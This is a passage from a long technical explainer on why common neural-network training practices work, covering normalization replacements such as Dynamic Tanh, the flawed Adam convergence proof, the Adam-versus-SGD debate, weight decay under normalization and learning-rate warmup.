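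Changing the length of the weight vector does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and every gradient step makes the vector longer. If the vector has length 1 and an oversized step has length 3, the vector's new length is √10, and the change in length alone cuts the curvature to a tenth. A step that is too large therefore partly corrects the problem it causes. This is a good example of the small, teachable facts that Rahimi asked for.

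*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews later findings, most of which agree. It cites Arora and others for an analysis of how batch normalization automatically tunes the learning rate, and Bjorck and others (2018) for the finding that it moderates outlier eigenvalues, which correspond to the few directions where the loss curves much more steeply than elsewhere. The second finding supports the smoothness account and makes it more precise, since the most steeply curved direction limits the learning rate. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) link normalization layers to falling sharpness, which helps a network do well on new data. In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues had only suggested that smoothing might lead training to flatter minima, and left the question to others.

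Researchers broadly agree that normalization makes networks easier to optimize, but they do not agree on a single explanation. Several of the leading explanations involve curvature. Other proposed benefits, such as steadier gradient flow through the layers and less dependence on the starting weights, overlap with these explanations, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Some researchers still invoke internal covariate shift, although that explanation has been refuted. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (December 2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues wrote that keeping a function's outputs centred on zero "could reduce internal covariate shifts". In the same paper, they cite Santurkar and colleagues as evidence that normalization stabilizes training and smooths the loss.

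### Replacing the layer with a curve

Most current language models are Transformers, which pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. They use other kinds of normalization layer. Layer normalization has the same formula as batch normalization but takes the mean and variance over the numbers that represent one token, so the result does not depend on the rest of the batch. RMSNorm, which Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Designers of new architectures often replace attention, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, they almost always keep the normalization layers.

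Researchers had already shown that some image networks could be trained without normalization layers. Fixup (2019) sets the starting weights so that activations and gradients do not grow out of control early in training. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues trained strong image networks without normalization, but in its place they needed special starting weights, constraints on the weights, a cap on large gradients, and heavy use of altered training images and other protections against overfitting.

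These methods did not carry over easily to the Vision Transformer, which handles patches of an image as tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried Fixup on one. Even after a search for a better learning rate, Fixup reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, against 82.3% for layer normalization.

They arrived at their own replacement by plotting layer normalization's outputs against its inputs in trained networks. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. The layer treats each token linearly, but it scales tokens by different amounts because it divides each one by its own standard deviation. It doubles a token's values if their standard deviation is 0.5, and divides them by ten if it is 10. Tokens with small values therefore give steep lines near the centre of the plot, and those with extreme values give shallow lines further out. Together these lines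 resemble the function tanh, which rises steeply around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1.

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) uses that curve directly:

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

Each layer has one α, which usually starts at 0.5 and is adjusted during training. At that starting value, tanh(αx) turns an input of 0.2 into 0.10, an input of 1 into 0.46 and an input of 50 into 1.00. Small inputs keep roughly their proportions, while extreme ones are squashed. The layer computes no mean or variance and transforms each input independently of the others.

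On ImageNet, the group replaced layer normalization with DyT and kept the training settings the same. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 82.5% for a Vision Transformer and from 83.1% to 83.6% for a larger one. For two sizes of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, it stayed at 83.7% in one and rose from 84.3% to 84.4% in the other. The gains are small, but people had not expected DyT to do as well as layer normalization.

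For language models, the group trained four sizes of LLaMA on 200 billion tokens each.

| Model | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Starting α in attention | Starting α elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 13B | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 34B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The average scores on 15 language tests agreed to three decimal places at every size.

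The paper calls DyT a drop-in replacement, but the language models needed two further changes. The first was an extra trainable number that multiplies each token's representation as it enters the network. It starts at the square root of the model's width (the count of numbers per token), which is 64 for a width of 4,096. Without it, the activations were too small at the beginning and the models had difficulty starting to learn. The second was to tune the starting value of α, which the group did by training each model on 30 billion tokens and comparing losses. Wider models needed smaller starting values, while depth made little difference.

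DyT removes the statistics but keeps much of the rescaling and squashing. During training, α closely follows one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network learns part of what a normalization layer would have computed. Both tanh and α matter. Removing tanh while keeping α made two Vision Transformers diverge, and holding α fixed while keeping tanh lowered accuracy in the smaller of the standard models from 82.5% to 81.1%.

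The swap cut ImageNet accuracy in two older convolutional networks that use batch normalization, from 76.2% to 68.9% in ResNet-50 and from 72.7% to 71.0% in VGG19. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because these networks normalize after every weight layer, whereas a Transformer does so only once every several layers.

### Looking for a better curve

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on DyT, asked whether another curve would do better than tanh. They first altered candidate functions one property at a time in a Vision Transformer. Training failed when they shifted a function by 2 in either direction, or made it flat over a wide stretch around zero. Training succeeded with functions that rise and then fall, but accuracy dropped by a percentage point or more.

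A strict bound helped but was not necessary. The function arcsinh grows slowly without limit and still reached 82.2%, and clipping it added only 0.1 or 0.2 points. A straight line, which grows faster, failed.

They then compared a long list of functions with the right properties and picked the winner, which they call Derf:

Derf(x) = γ × erf(αx + s) + β

The function erf is another S-shaped curve, a rescaled cumulative normal distribution, and s is a trainable shift. Derf scored 82.8% on the Vision Transformer, compared with 82.3% for layer normalization. But the group had chosen Derf because it did well on that task and on image generation, so those scores probably overstate its advantage a little. Tests on other kinds of data are more convincing. Accuracy on DNA sequences rose from 85.2% to 85.7% in one model and from 86.9% to 87.3% in another, and the loss of two speech models fell by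 0.02. In a small GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, Derf only tied with layer normalization at a loss of 2.94, while DyT had a loss of 2.97.

Models with DyT or Derf also fitted their training data slightly worse than models with normalization. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve adapts less to the training data than a layer that recomputes its statistics, and so protects against overfitting. If they are right, the advantage should shrink or vanish with plenty of data. The tie on GPT-2 is consistent with this, but it's only one comparison.

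### Evidence from 2026

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, varied the amount of data directly. In a GPT-2-type model with 64 million weights, trained on only a million tokens, replacing normalization with DyT lowered the loss on new text from 9.38 to 6.82. The normalized model had memorized its training text almost completely. Both models were poor, since assigning equal probability to all 50,257 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.8. With 118 million tokens, DyT did worse than normalization, with a loss of 4.31 against 3.63. When Verma doubled the length of training, the gap shrank from 19% to about 11%, so part of DyT's disadvantage was slower learning.

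Verma attributes both effects to squashing, which limits what the network can memorize but also what it can learn. Replacing tanh with a hard cut-off at −1 and 1 gave the same reversal, which supports this explanation. With 118 million tokens, raising the starting α from 0.5 to 3 reduced DyT's penalty from 42% to 15.5%, which Verma attributes to weaker squashing. But for a given input, a larger α squashes more. An input of 3 gives αx = 1.5 when α is 0.5, and 9 when α is 3, which is well into the flat part of the curve. Verma's reading can only be right if the inputs shrink enough to make up for this.

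Of six small Llama-type models trained with DyT, each with about 89 million weights, two got stuck at a loss of about 7.4 and never recovered, whereas no GPT-2-type run failed this way. Verma then replaced the features that distinguish Llama from GPT-2 one at a time and ran each version three times. All three runs trained when an ordinary feed-forward layer replaced SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer that multiplies two transformed copies of its input together. When Verma kept SwiGLU and replaced either of two other features, two of the three runs failed. SwiGLU's multiplication can produce very large numbers, which would push DyT onto the flat part of its curve, where gradients almost vanish.

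That mechanism is plausible, but the sample is tiny. At this data size, five of the nine runs that kept SwiGLU failed. If every run had that same chance of failing, with or without SwiGLU, three in a row would still succeed about 9% of the time.

SwiGLU also can't fully explain the failures, because Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models use it too, and all four sizes trained well. The recipes differed in other ways. Verma's main runs started α at 2, while the highest value Zhu and colleagues found best at any width was 1. Verma also describes no extra multiplier at the network's input. The failures therefore show that DyT is risky when swapped in without tuning, which is how a busy builder would probably use it, but they are weaker evidence about the tuned version.

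A stronger challenge came from Alibaba's Qwen team and academic collaborators. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained models with two billion weights on 120 billion tokens. At the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, the DyT model quickly diverged. Of the four lower rates they tried, only the lowest, 0.0005, worked, and the final loss was 2.216 against 1.964 with RMSNorm. (The paper's text gives the gap as 0.259, but these two figures differ by 0.252.)

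In large language models, a few of the numbers that represent a token are enormous, often in the same positions for nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues argue that the network uses these outliers, together with the normalization layer, to control the size of the other numbers.

For example, if a token has only four numbers, 1, −1, 1 and 1, their root mean square is 1, and RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If the last number is 20 instead, the root mean square is about 10, so the first three shrink to about 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The network can therefore shrink all the other numbers by changing one. The outlier itself comes out at about 2, but the network can cancel it with a tiny γ in that position. In one of the group's models, the γ for the outlier's position fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed close to 1.

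DyT offers no such control. With α = 0.5, an input of 1 becomes 0.46 whether its neighbour is 1 or 20. As the explanation predicts, the largest activation in the DyT model was 73, against 6,000 in the baseline.

Qiu and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they kept RMSNorm and capped the activations. Training diverged with a cap of 100. With a cap of 1,000 it did not diverge, but the final loss was 0.006 higher. This suggests that the network depends on its outliers, though a cap might do damage for some other reason. The second test is better because it supplies the supposed function by other means, using learned gates that multiply each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Gates in the attention layers let DyT train at the baseline's learning rate, and at DyT's best rate the gap to a baseline with the same gates was 0.084. When they also put gates after the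 normalization layers and their DyT replacements, the gap was 0.018.

That result is good evidence that much of normalization's benefit in this recipe comes from rescaling. It is less clear why a network should need to rescale itself, and the authors say they did not investigate this. Their subtitle, which calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for Transformer training", is too strong. The LLaMA models with DyT could not do such rescaling in their normalization layers, yet they ended within 0.01 of the baseline.

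But a difference of 0.01 may not be a tie. Qiu and colleagues discuss differences as small as 0.003 as if they were meaningful. By that standard, DyT did a little worse than RMSNorm in the 7B and 13B models. The LLaMA runs were also short. SmolLM3 has fewer than half as many weights as the smallest LLaMA model tested, but it trained on 56 times as many tokens. Success over 200 billion tokens does not show whether a replacement will hold up over ten trillion.

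### How both results can be right

As with momentum, whether a normalization layer seems necessary can depend on the learning rate. Suppose the steepest curvature is 10 with the layer and 20 without it, so that the limit on the learning rate is 0.2 with the layer and 0.1 without. A builder who removes the layer and trains at 0.05 sees the run converge and decides that the layer is unnecessary, while another who removes it and trains at 0.15 sees the run diverge and decides that it is essential.

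A difference in learning rates may explain much of the disagreement over DyT. Zhu and colleagues trained their 7B and 13B models at 0.0003 and their larger models at half that, for both kinds of layer. Qiu and colleagues' baseline used 0.0043, about 14 times the higher of these rates. If normalization helps mainly by allowing large learning rates, as the smoothness account holds, it should matter much more in Qiu and colleagues' recipe. The models differ in other ways, so this is only a guess. Someone could check it by training the two-billion-weight model with RMSNorm at 0.0005 as well. A loss near DyT's 2.216 would mean that most of the gap comes from the lower learning rate.

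Other parts of a recipe may also do some of what normalization does. The gates can do the rescaling, and a well-chosen α and input multiplier can keep activations in a workable range from the start. Santurkar and colleagues left ResNets out of their experiments for a similar reason. Each ResNet block adds its input to its output, and these connections seem to provide several of the same benefits as batch normalization.

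When DyT replaced batch normalization, ResNet-50 lost 7.3 points and VGG19 lost only 1.7, although that overlap suggests a ResNet should suffer less than a VGG network. Both networks used settings chosen for batch normalization, which may have hurt one more than the other, but nobody could have predicted the result from the existing explanations.

Verma proposed a simple rule for making such predictions. The builder trains with DyT for 500 steps, measures the share of activations on the flat part of the curve, and continues with DyT only if the share is above 43%. The rule was right in 9 of the 12 GPT-2 settings that Verma used to choose the threshold. When Verma chose the threshold on some model sizes and tested it on another, the rule was right half the time.

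## Adam and weight decay: a faulty proof and a misdescribed regularizer

Nearly every recent language model recipe with normalization layers uses AdamW, which combines the optimizer Adam with weight decay. People have trained good models with both, even though the proof published with Adam turned out to be wrong and the textbook explanation of weight decay fails wherever a normalization layer follows the weights.

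### Adam's update

For each weight, Adam keeps one running average of the gradient g and another of its square. At step t it computes:

m = β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β1^t) and v̂ = v / (1 − β2^t)

new weight = old weight − lr × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The third line is the bias correction, which Kingma and Ba (2014) added in *Adam* because both averages start at zero and are too small at first. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lists their recommended settings as a learning rate of 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10^-8.

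Suppose a weight's gradient is always 2. After one step, m is 0.2 and v is 0.004. Without bias correction, the weight would move by 0.2/√0.004, or about 3.2 learning rates. With it, m̂ is 2, v̂ is 4, and the weight moves by one learning rate. A constant gradient of 0.002 would give practically the same step. If the gradient instead flips between 2 and −2, v̂ stays at 4 but the values averaged in m nearly cancel, and the steps settle at about 5% of the learning rate. So Adam's step size depends mostly on how consistently a weight's gradients have the same sign, not on how large they are.

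### The hole in the proof

Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret goes to zero. Regret is the total loss an optimizer accumulates, minus the total loss of the best single setting of the weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar identified a mistake in the proof.

The proof adds up the squared distance between the current weight and the best one at every step, multiplied by the change in √v/lr from the previous step. It then replaces each distance with the largest possible distance. This gives a valid upper bound only if none of the changes is negative, so the effective learning rate, lr/√v, must never rise. In Adam it can rise after a large gradient, as that gradient's contribution to the running average v shrinks.

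Reddi and colleagues built a problem in which this ruins the result. A single weight x must stay between −1 and 1. At every third step the loss is Cx, with C greater than 2, and at the other steps it is −x. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. They set β1 to 0 and β2 to 1/(1 + C²). With C = 3, β2 is 0.1, and after a few rounds the moves, in units of the learning rate, settle as follows.

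| Step | Gradient | v | Move under gradient descent | Move under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Total | | | −1 | +0.68 |

Adam divides the one large, informative gradient by a large number and the two small ones by small numbers, so it drifts to x = 1, the worst available point.

Nobody trains with β2 = 0.1, and at the usual 0.999, v barely changes between steps, the total becomes −0.52, and Adam moves in the right direction. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β1 below √β2, Adam fails on some problem. In one of their tests, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, the gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again finished at the wrong end.

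Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate cannot rise. It did better than Adam in their tests on two small image datasets. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that AMSGrad's proof was also flawed, because it treats settings that can differ from step to step as if they were equal, and they offered repairs.

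Practice hardly changed. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave Reddi and colleagues a best paper award in 2018 and gave Adam its test of time award in 2025. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) note that Adam still seems more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees, and that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used settings that the 2018 theorem covers. Builders had chosen Adam because it trained their networks, so the flaw in its proof gave them no reason to stop using it.

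A later reply, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), explains why the theorem and builders' experience do not conflict. A longer version by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, followed in 2026. Reddi and colleagues fix the settings and then construct a problem on which those settings fail, whereas builders pick settings for a problem they already have. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that for a given class of problems, Adam converges if β2 is above some threshold and β1 is below √β2, though with noisy batches it may only get near a point where the gradient vanishes. If β2 is too small, Adam can diverge. They also tried 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2 on each of two image datasets. When β2 was large, almost any β1 worked. When both were small, the error was 1.4 times as high in one region.

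The threshold depends on properties of the loss that builders can't easily measure in a real network, so the theorem does not give a value for β2. It does show that β2 may need to be raised for smaller batches, because they raise the threshold. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite language model experiments in which this helped. The original proof would not have provided even this modest prediction about changing the recipe, had it been correct.

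Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the negative result to every choice of β1 and β2, and to AdamW and the newer optimizer Muon. The losses in their example have slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ must be small enough for the chosen settings. The theorem is correct, but at settings such as β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999 the example does almost no harm, because δ must be below about 0.00075, which makes the average regret at most 0.0005 per step.

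### Whether Adam's solutions are worse

A second dispute concerned how well trained models do on new data. In May 2017, seven months before the alchemy speech, Recht and four colleagues argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) that adaptive optimizers, which scale the step separately for each weight, do worse than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update computed on batches. They supported this with a constructed problem and four experiments.

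In the constructed problem, each example's first feature is its label, +1 or −1. The next two features are always 1, and each remaining feature is specific to one training example, so it doesn't help classify new examples. Adaptive methods give every feature they use a weight of the same size, τ. A new example then scores τ × (label + 1 + 1), which is 3τ for a positive example and τ for a negative one, so the model classifies both as positive. SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, that solution scores new positive examples at about 0.99 and new negative ones at about −0.96, so it classifies them all correctly.

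SGD or SGD with momentum did best in every experiment. The clearest gap was on CIFAR-10, where SGD misclassified 7.65% of the test images, compared with 9.60% for the best adaptive method. In one of the two sentence-parsing tasks, the scores differed by only 0.13 (91.24 against 91.11). Wilson and colleagues tuned the starting learning rate and its decay schedule for each optimizer and left the other settings at their defaults.

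Engineers usually treat ε, one of those defaults, as a guard against division by zero, but it also controls how adaptive Adam is. If two weights have √v̂ of 0.01 and 1, then with ε = 10^-8 Adam divides their steps by numbers that differ a hundredfold. With ε = 100, it divides by 100.01 and 101, so both weights get almost the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate to compensate then turns Adam into SGD with momentum. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) concluded that a fully tuned Adam should never lose to momentum, and asked whether this holds with a realistic amount of tuning.

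Using the original CIFAR-10 code and tuning only the learning rate, they got the same ranking as Wilson and colleagues. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. Across four of their tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. Their best ImageNet model, trained with a close relative of Adam, used ε = 9,475.

Adam with a very large ε hardly adapts, so a tie on image tasks doesn't show that adapting helps there. But the choice of optimizer clearly mattered on a Transformer language model, where Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target loss.

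Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, tried to repeat all four of the 2017 experiments. Their CIFAR-10 results matched the published ones almost exactly, but their results for a language model trained on *War and Peace* supported the opposite conclusion. In one parsing task they could not match the published losses even after retuning, and in the other the old software ran out of memory before training finished. They also constructed a problem on which an adaptive method generalizes better than SGD, so constructed problems cannot settle the question for real networks.

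Their main experiment separated the direction of each step from its length, since both change when a builder swaps optimizers. In their method, called grafting, they computed the steps two optimizers would take, then moved in the direction of one step by the length of the other. One of the optimizers was AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam that adds up all past squared gradients, so its steps keep shrinking. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

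| Step lengths from | SGD's directions | Adam's directions | AdaGrad's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Adam | 74.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| AdaGrad | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

AdaGrad does poorly on images because of its step lengths; its directions are fine. On English-to-French translation the ranking of step lengths was reversed, and AdaGrad's gave the best scores with all three directions. When several newer optimizers, including AMSGrad, were run with AdaGrad's step lengths, their training curves were nearly identical. This may partly explain why AMSGrad never displaced Adam.

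### An ablation depends on its tuning

Replacing Adam with SGD is an ablation, and the CIFAR-10 results show that its result can disappear or reverse when more settings are tuned. Choi and colleagues found the same when they revisited a second published comparison. SGD did slightly better than Adam on *War and Peace* when only the learning rate was tuned, but Adam did better when everything was tuned.

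The difference measured in an ablation reflects both the effect of the part and how well the settings suit each version. Builders usually tune the recipe with the part in place, so removing it tends to look worse than it should. Giving both versions the same search doesn't fully solve this, because one may need values that the search leaves out. Wilson and colleagues treated each optimizer equally in this sense and reported the CIFAR-10 experiment accurately, but their finding was about Adam with its default ε, and readers could easily take it to apply to Adam in general.

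Full tuning also takes much more computation. Trying five values for each of four settings takes 625 runs per version, while tuning the learning rate alone takes five. Choi and colleagues used random search with 10 to 100 runs, and fewer than 20 would often have been enough, but only after earlier experiments had narrowed the ranges to search.

### Why Adam wins on language

Adam usually trains large language models faster than SGD. There are several explanations for this, and most have at least one experiment in their favour. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) reviews these explanations and tests many of them under one setup.

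One explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD is that some words are much more frequent than others. If one token makes up 10% of a text and another 0.001%, the rare one contributes about 10,000 times less to the average gradient, so SGD learns it much more slowly. Adam divides by the usual size of the gradient, so it learns both at a similar pace. Kunstner and others (2024) supported this explanation by showing that SGD lowers the loss on frequent tokens much faster than on rare ones. Kunstner and Bach (2025) proved that, for a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one, the advantage of adaptive methods grows with vocabulary size.

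But rare tokens can't fully explain Adam's advantage. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a GPT model on the human genome, using a vocabulary of five tokens with nearly equal frequencies, and Adam still performed better. It also performs better on some regression tasks, which have no classes that could be rare.

Another explanation is that Adam behaves like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam's step is g/|g|, which is sign descent. In 2023 Kunstner and others removed the noise from random batches by computing each gradient on all the data, and Adam kept its advantage. This counts against the older view that Adam does better because it handles occasional extreme gradients from unlucky batches. Sign descent with momentum behaved much like Adam in the same setting. This is good evidence about which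 part of Adam matters, but it doesn't explain why ignoring the size of the gradient should suit language models.

Other researchers point to the architecture, particularly attention. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a 50-million-weight GPT with gated convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens in a fixed pattern. SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's with attention and about 10% higher without it, so attention isn't necessary for the gap. Replacing ReLU, a function applied inside each layer, with the smoother GeLU shifted the advantage towards Adam.

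Recent studies have found that whether Adam beats SGD depends partly on batch size. Srećković and colleagues (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD does badly on language models with large batches, but approaches or even beats Adam with small ones. They wrote that no earlier explanation directly accounts for this. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues then found that the advantage moved from SGD to Adam as batches grew, in language, images, genomes and graphs, with Transformers and with other networks. The crossover came at very different batch sizes, and at much larger ones for images. Large batches average out noise, which should help a method that relies on the sign of each gradient.

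Part of the pattern at the smallest batches comes from the tuning. To keep the search small, the group set β1 equal to β2 in its main experiments. When they tuned the two separately at batch sizes near 1, Adam came closer to SGD.

They also offer a mathematical model of the crossover. In the model, depending on the noise and two measures of the loss's smoothness, the better optimizer can change with batch size, or either one can win at every batch size. This fits what they observed, but a builder with a new recipe would have to measure those quantities before using the model to predict the winner, and for now it is easier to try both optimizers.

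### What weight decay does

The textbook account of weight decay begins with an L2 penalty, which adds λw²/2 to the loss for every weight w. The penalty favours small weights, small weights are supposed to make for a simpler function, and a simpler function should do better on new data. Its gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

new w = (1 − lr × λ) × old w − lr × g

This shrinks the weight slightly and then applies the ordinary update. For gradient descent, then, the penalty and weight decay are the same thing.

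In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out that adding an L2 penalty to the loss is not equivalent to weight decay in Adam. The penalty's gradient passes through Adam's averages, and Adam divides it by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose λ = 0.01 and two weights both have size 1, but one has gradients around 10 and the other around 0.1. The penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. After the division, its contribution is about 0.001 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks the second a hundred times faster. Software libraries had been calling this weight decay.

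Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − lr × λ at each step and keeps the decay out of Adam's running averages. They reported that this change made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum on image classification, where Adam had usually done worse. Some of Adam's reputation for generalizing badly may have come from the misapplied penalty. People still confuse the terms "L2 regularization" and "weight decay". The BERT paper, as Heilman and Mohanty quote it, describes "L2 weight decay of 0.01", although BERT's published code applies the decay separately, as AdamW does.

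AdamW fixed the implementation of weight decay, but the textbook explanation, that smaller weights give a simpler function, fails for weights that feed a normalization layer. The layer cancels their overall scale, so halving them leaves the network computing exactly the same function.

Decay still changes how these weights learn. Halving them doubles their gradient, as the stretched loss surface in the previous section implies. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves a weight vector of length 2 with a gradient of length 0.5 by 0.05, which turns it by about 0.025 radians. At length 1, the gradient is 1, so the vector moves by 0.1 and turns by about 0.1 radians. Only the direction affects the output, so halving the weights has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Twan van Laarhoven pointed out in 2017 that the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the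 squared length of the weight vector.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each update lengthens the vector while decay shortens it:

new length² = (1 − lr × λ)² × length² + (lr × gradient length)²

The two effects balance when 2 × lr × λ × length² is about equal to the last term. At that point every step turns the vector by an angle of about

√(2 × lr × λ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. It doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights or of the gradients. When the vector is too long, decay outweighs the updates and shortens it, and when it is too short, the updates lengthen it. The same formula holds approximately for AdamW, where a learning rate of 0.0005 with λ = 0.1, the decay used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, also gives 0.01 radians. Momentum changes the exact figure because it makes successive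 steps similar.

This account passes the interventionist test, since it predicts what would happen without the decay. The vector would keep growing and turn more and more slowly. A rising learning rate could make up for this. For plain SGD on a network in which normalization cancels the scale of all the weights, dropping the decay and multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − lr × λ)² at every step produces exactly the same sequence of functions. In the example above, the learning rate would rise by 0.01% per step, making it 2.7 times as high after 10,000 steps and about 22,000 times as high after 100,000. This schedule comes from Li and Arora, and Agarwal and colleagues include it in their survey of learning rates.

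An ablation that removes weight decay but keeps the learning rate fixed therefore also changes the effective learning rate, and retuning the learning rate might change the result.

The argument doesn't cover every weight. The last layer of a language model usually has no normalization after it, so the scale of its weights affects the output. In a typical Transformer, a block's output is added to a running sum before the next normalization layer, so the scale of one block's weights does not cancel exactly. The textbook account could still hold for some of these weights.

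In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), Francesco D'Angelo, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that weight decay helps both image networks and language models by changing the course of training, not by acting as an explicit penalty. In image networks that see the data many times, it helps keep the noise of SGD at a useful level. Language models see most of their text about once and have little chance to memorize it, so there is hardly any overfitting to prevent. Decay still lowered their training loss, which the textbook account doesn't explain, because a penalty on the weights should make the training data harder to fit. It also prevented sudden divergence in a low-precision number format used to save time and memory.

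A 2025 result from Aaron Defazio tests the balance between growth and decay more directly. At the balance, the ratio of gradient length to weight length under SGD is √(2λ/lr). If the learning rate falls to a tenth, the ratio should rise by a factor of about 3.2, provided the weights have time to adjust. Defazio reported that gradients grow rapidly near the end of long language model runs, and traced this to the combination of weight decay, normalization layers and a falling learning rate. When he lowered the normalized layers' weight decay along with the learning rate, the growth disappeared and the loss improved.

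If someone copies λ = 0.1 from a published recipe and then halves the learning rate, the formula implies that the weights will eventually turn about 71% as far per step as before, rather than half as far. This happens once the lengths have adjusted, which takes tens of thousands of steps at these settings. Someone who thinks of decay only as a preference for small weights would have no reason to expect this.

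## Learning-rate warmup: one practice, several explanations

Most recent language model recipes also begin with warmup, in which the learning rate rises from about zero to its peak. Hardly anyone disputes that this helps, but researchers have explained it in at least half a dozen ways. Several of these explanations can be tested the same way. If warmup works by protecting training from some problem, fixing that problem directly should let a builder shorten or drop warmup.

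### The practice

The 2016 paper that introduced ResNets used an early version, a small constant learning rate for the start of training and a larger one afterwards. In 2017 Goyal and others introduced the linear ramp that is now standard:

lr at step t = peak lr × t / W

"Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD: Training ImageNet in 1 Hour" trains image networks with very large batches, multiplying the learning rate by k whenever the batch size grows by a factor of k. This rule assumes that the network changes little from one step to the next. That assumption is false at the beginning, so training starts with a low learning rate and raises it over a warmup of W steps.

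Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for engineers, gives the typical warmup for a language model's main training run as 1–5% of all steps in one place and 2,000 steps in another. These figures don't agree for every run length, since 2,000 steps is 10% of a 20,000-step run and 0.2% of a million-step run.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps using AdamW, both with and without warmup. The loss fell faster at first without warmup, but a run with a 5% warmup and the same peak learning rate soon overtook the run without it and stayed ahead. A good explanation of warmup therefore has to account for why a few bad steps at the start do lasting harm.

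### Unreliable averages in Adam

Liu and others proposed in 2019 that Adam needs warmup because its denominator, a running average of squared gradients, is based on very little data in the first few steps. A weight whose gradient is usually around 1 but happens to be 0.01 on the first batch still moves by a full learning rate, although that batch gave almost no evidence about where it should go. On this view, warmup keeps the steps small until the average is reliable. They built an optimizer, RAdam, that corrects for noise in the average to reduce the need for warmup.

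Ma and Yarats questioned this in 2021. As Kosson and colleagues summarize their result, RAdam behaves roughly like four steps of SGD with momentum, followed by Adam with a built-in warmup of about 2/(1 − β2) steps. RAdam's success therefore doesn't show that noise was the problem, because RAdam includes a form of the warmup it was supposed to replace. A plain warmup of fixed length may have the same effect, and Ma and Yarats called such "untuned warmup" adequate in their paper's title.

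With β2 = 0.999, RAdam's built-in warmup lasts about 2,000 steps, which is also the handbook's figure. With β2 = 0.95, the value used in the GPT-2 experiments, it lasts only 40. In those experiments, RAdam did better than AdamW without warmup but worse than AdamW with a longer warmup. The best result required more than 100 steps of ordinary warmup.

Other optimizers provide stronger evidence against the noise account. SGD and Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of its momentum, both need warmup in various settings, even though neither keeps an average of squared gradients. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) improved Adam by starting its average at random numbers with the same overall size as the first gradients. Random numbers contain no information about individual weights, so the improvement can't have come from more accurate estimates. Noise may still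 contribute, but it is not the main reason for warmup.

### Moving to flatter regions

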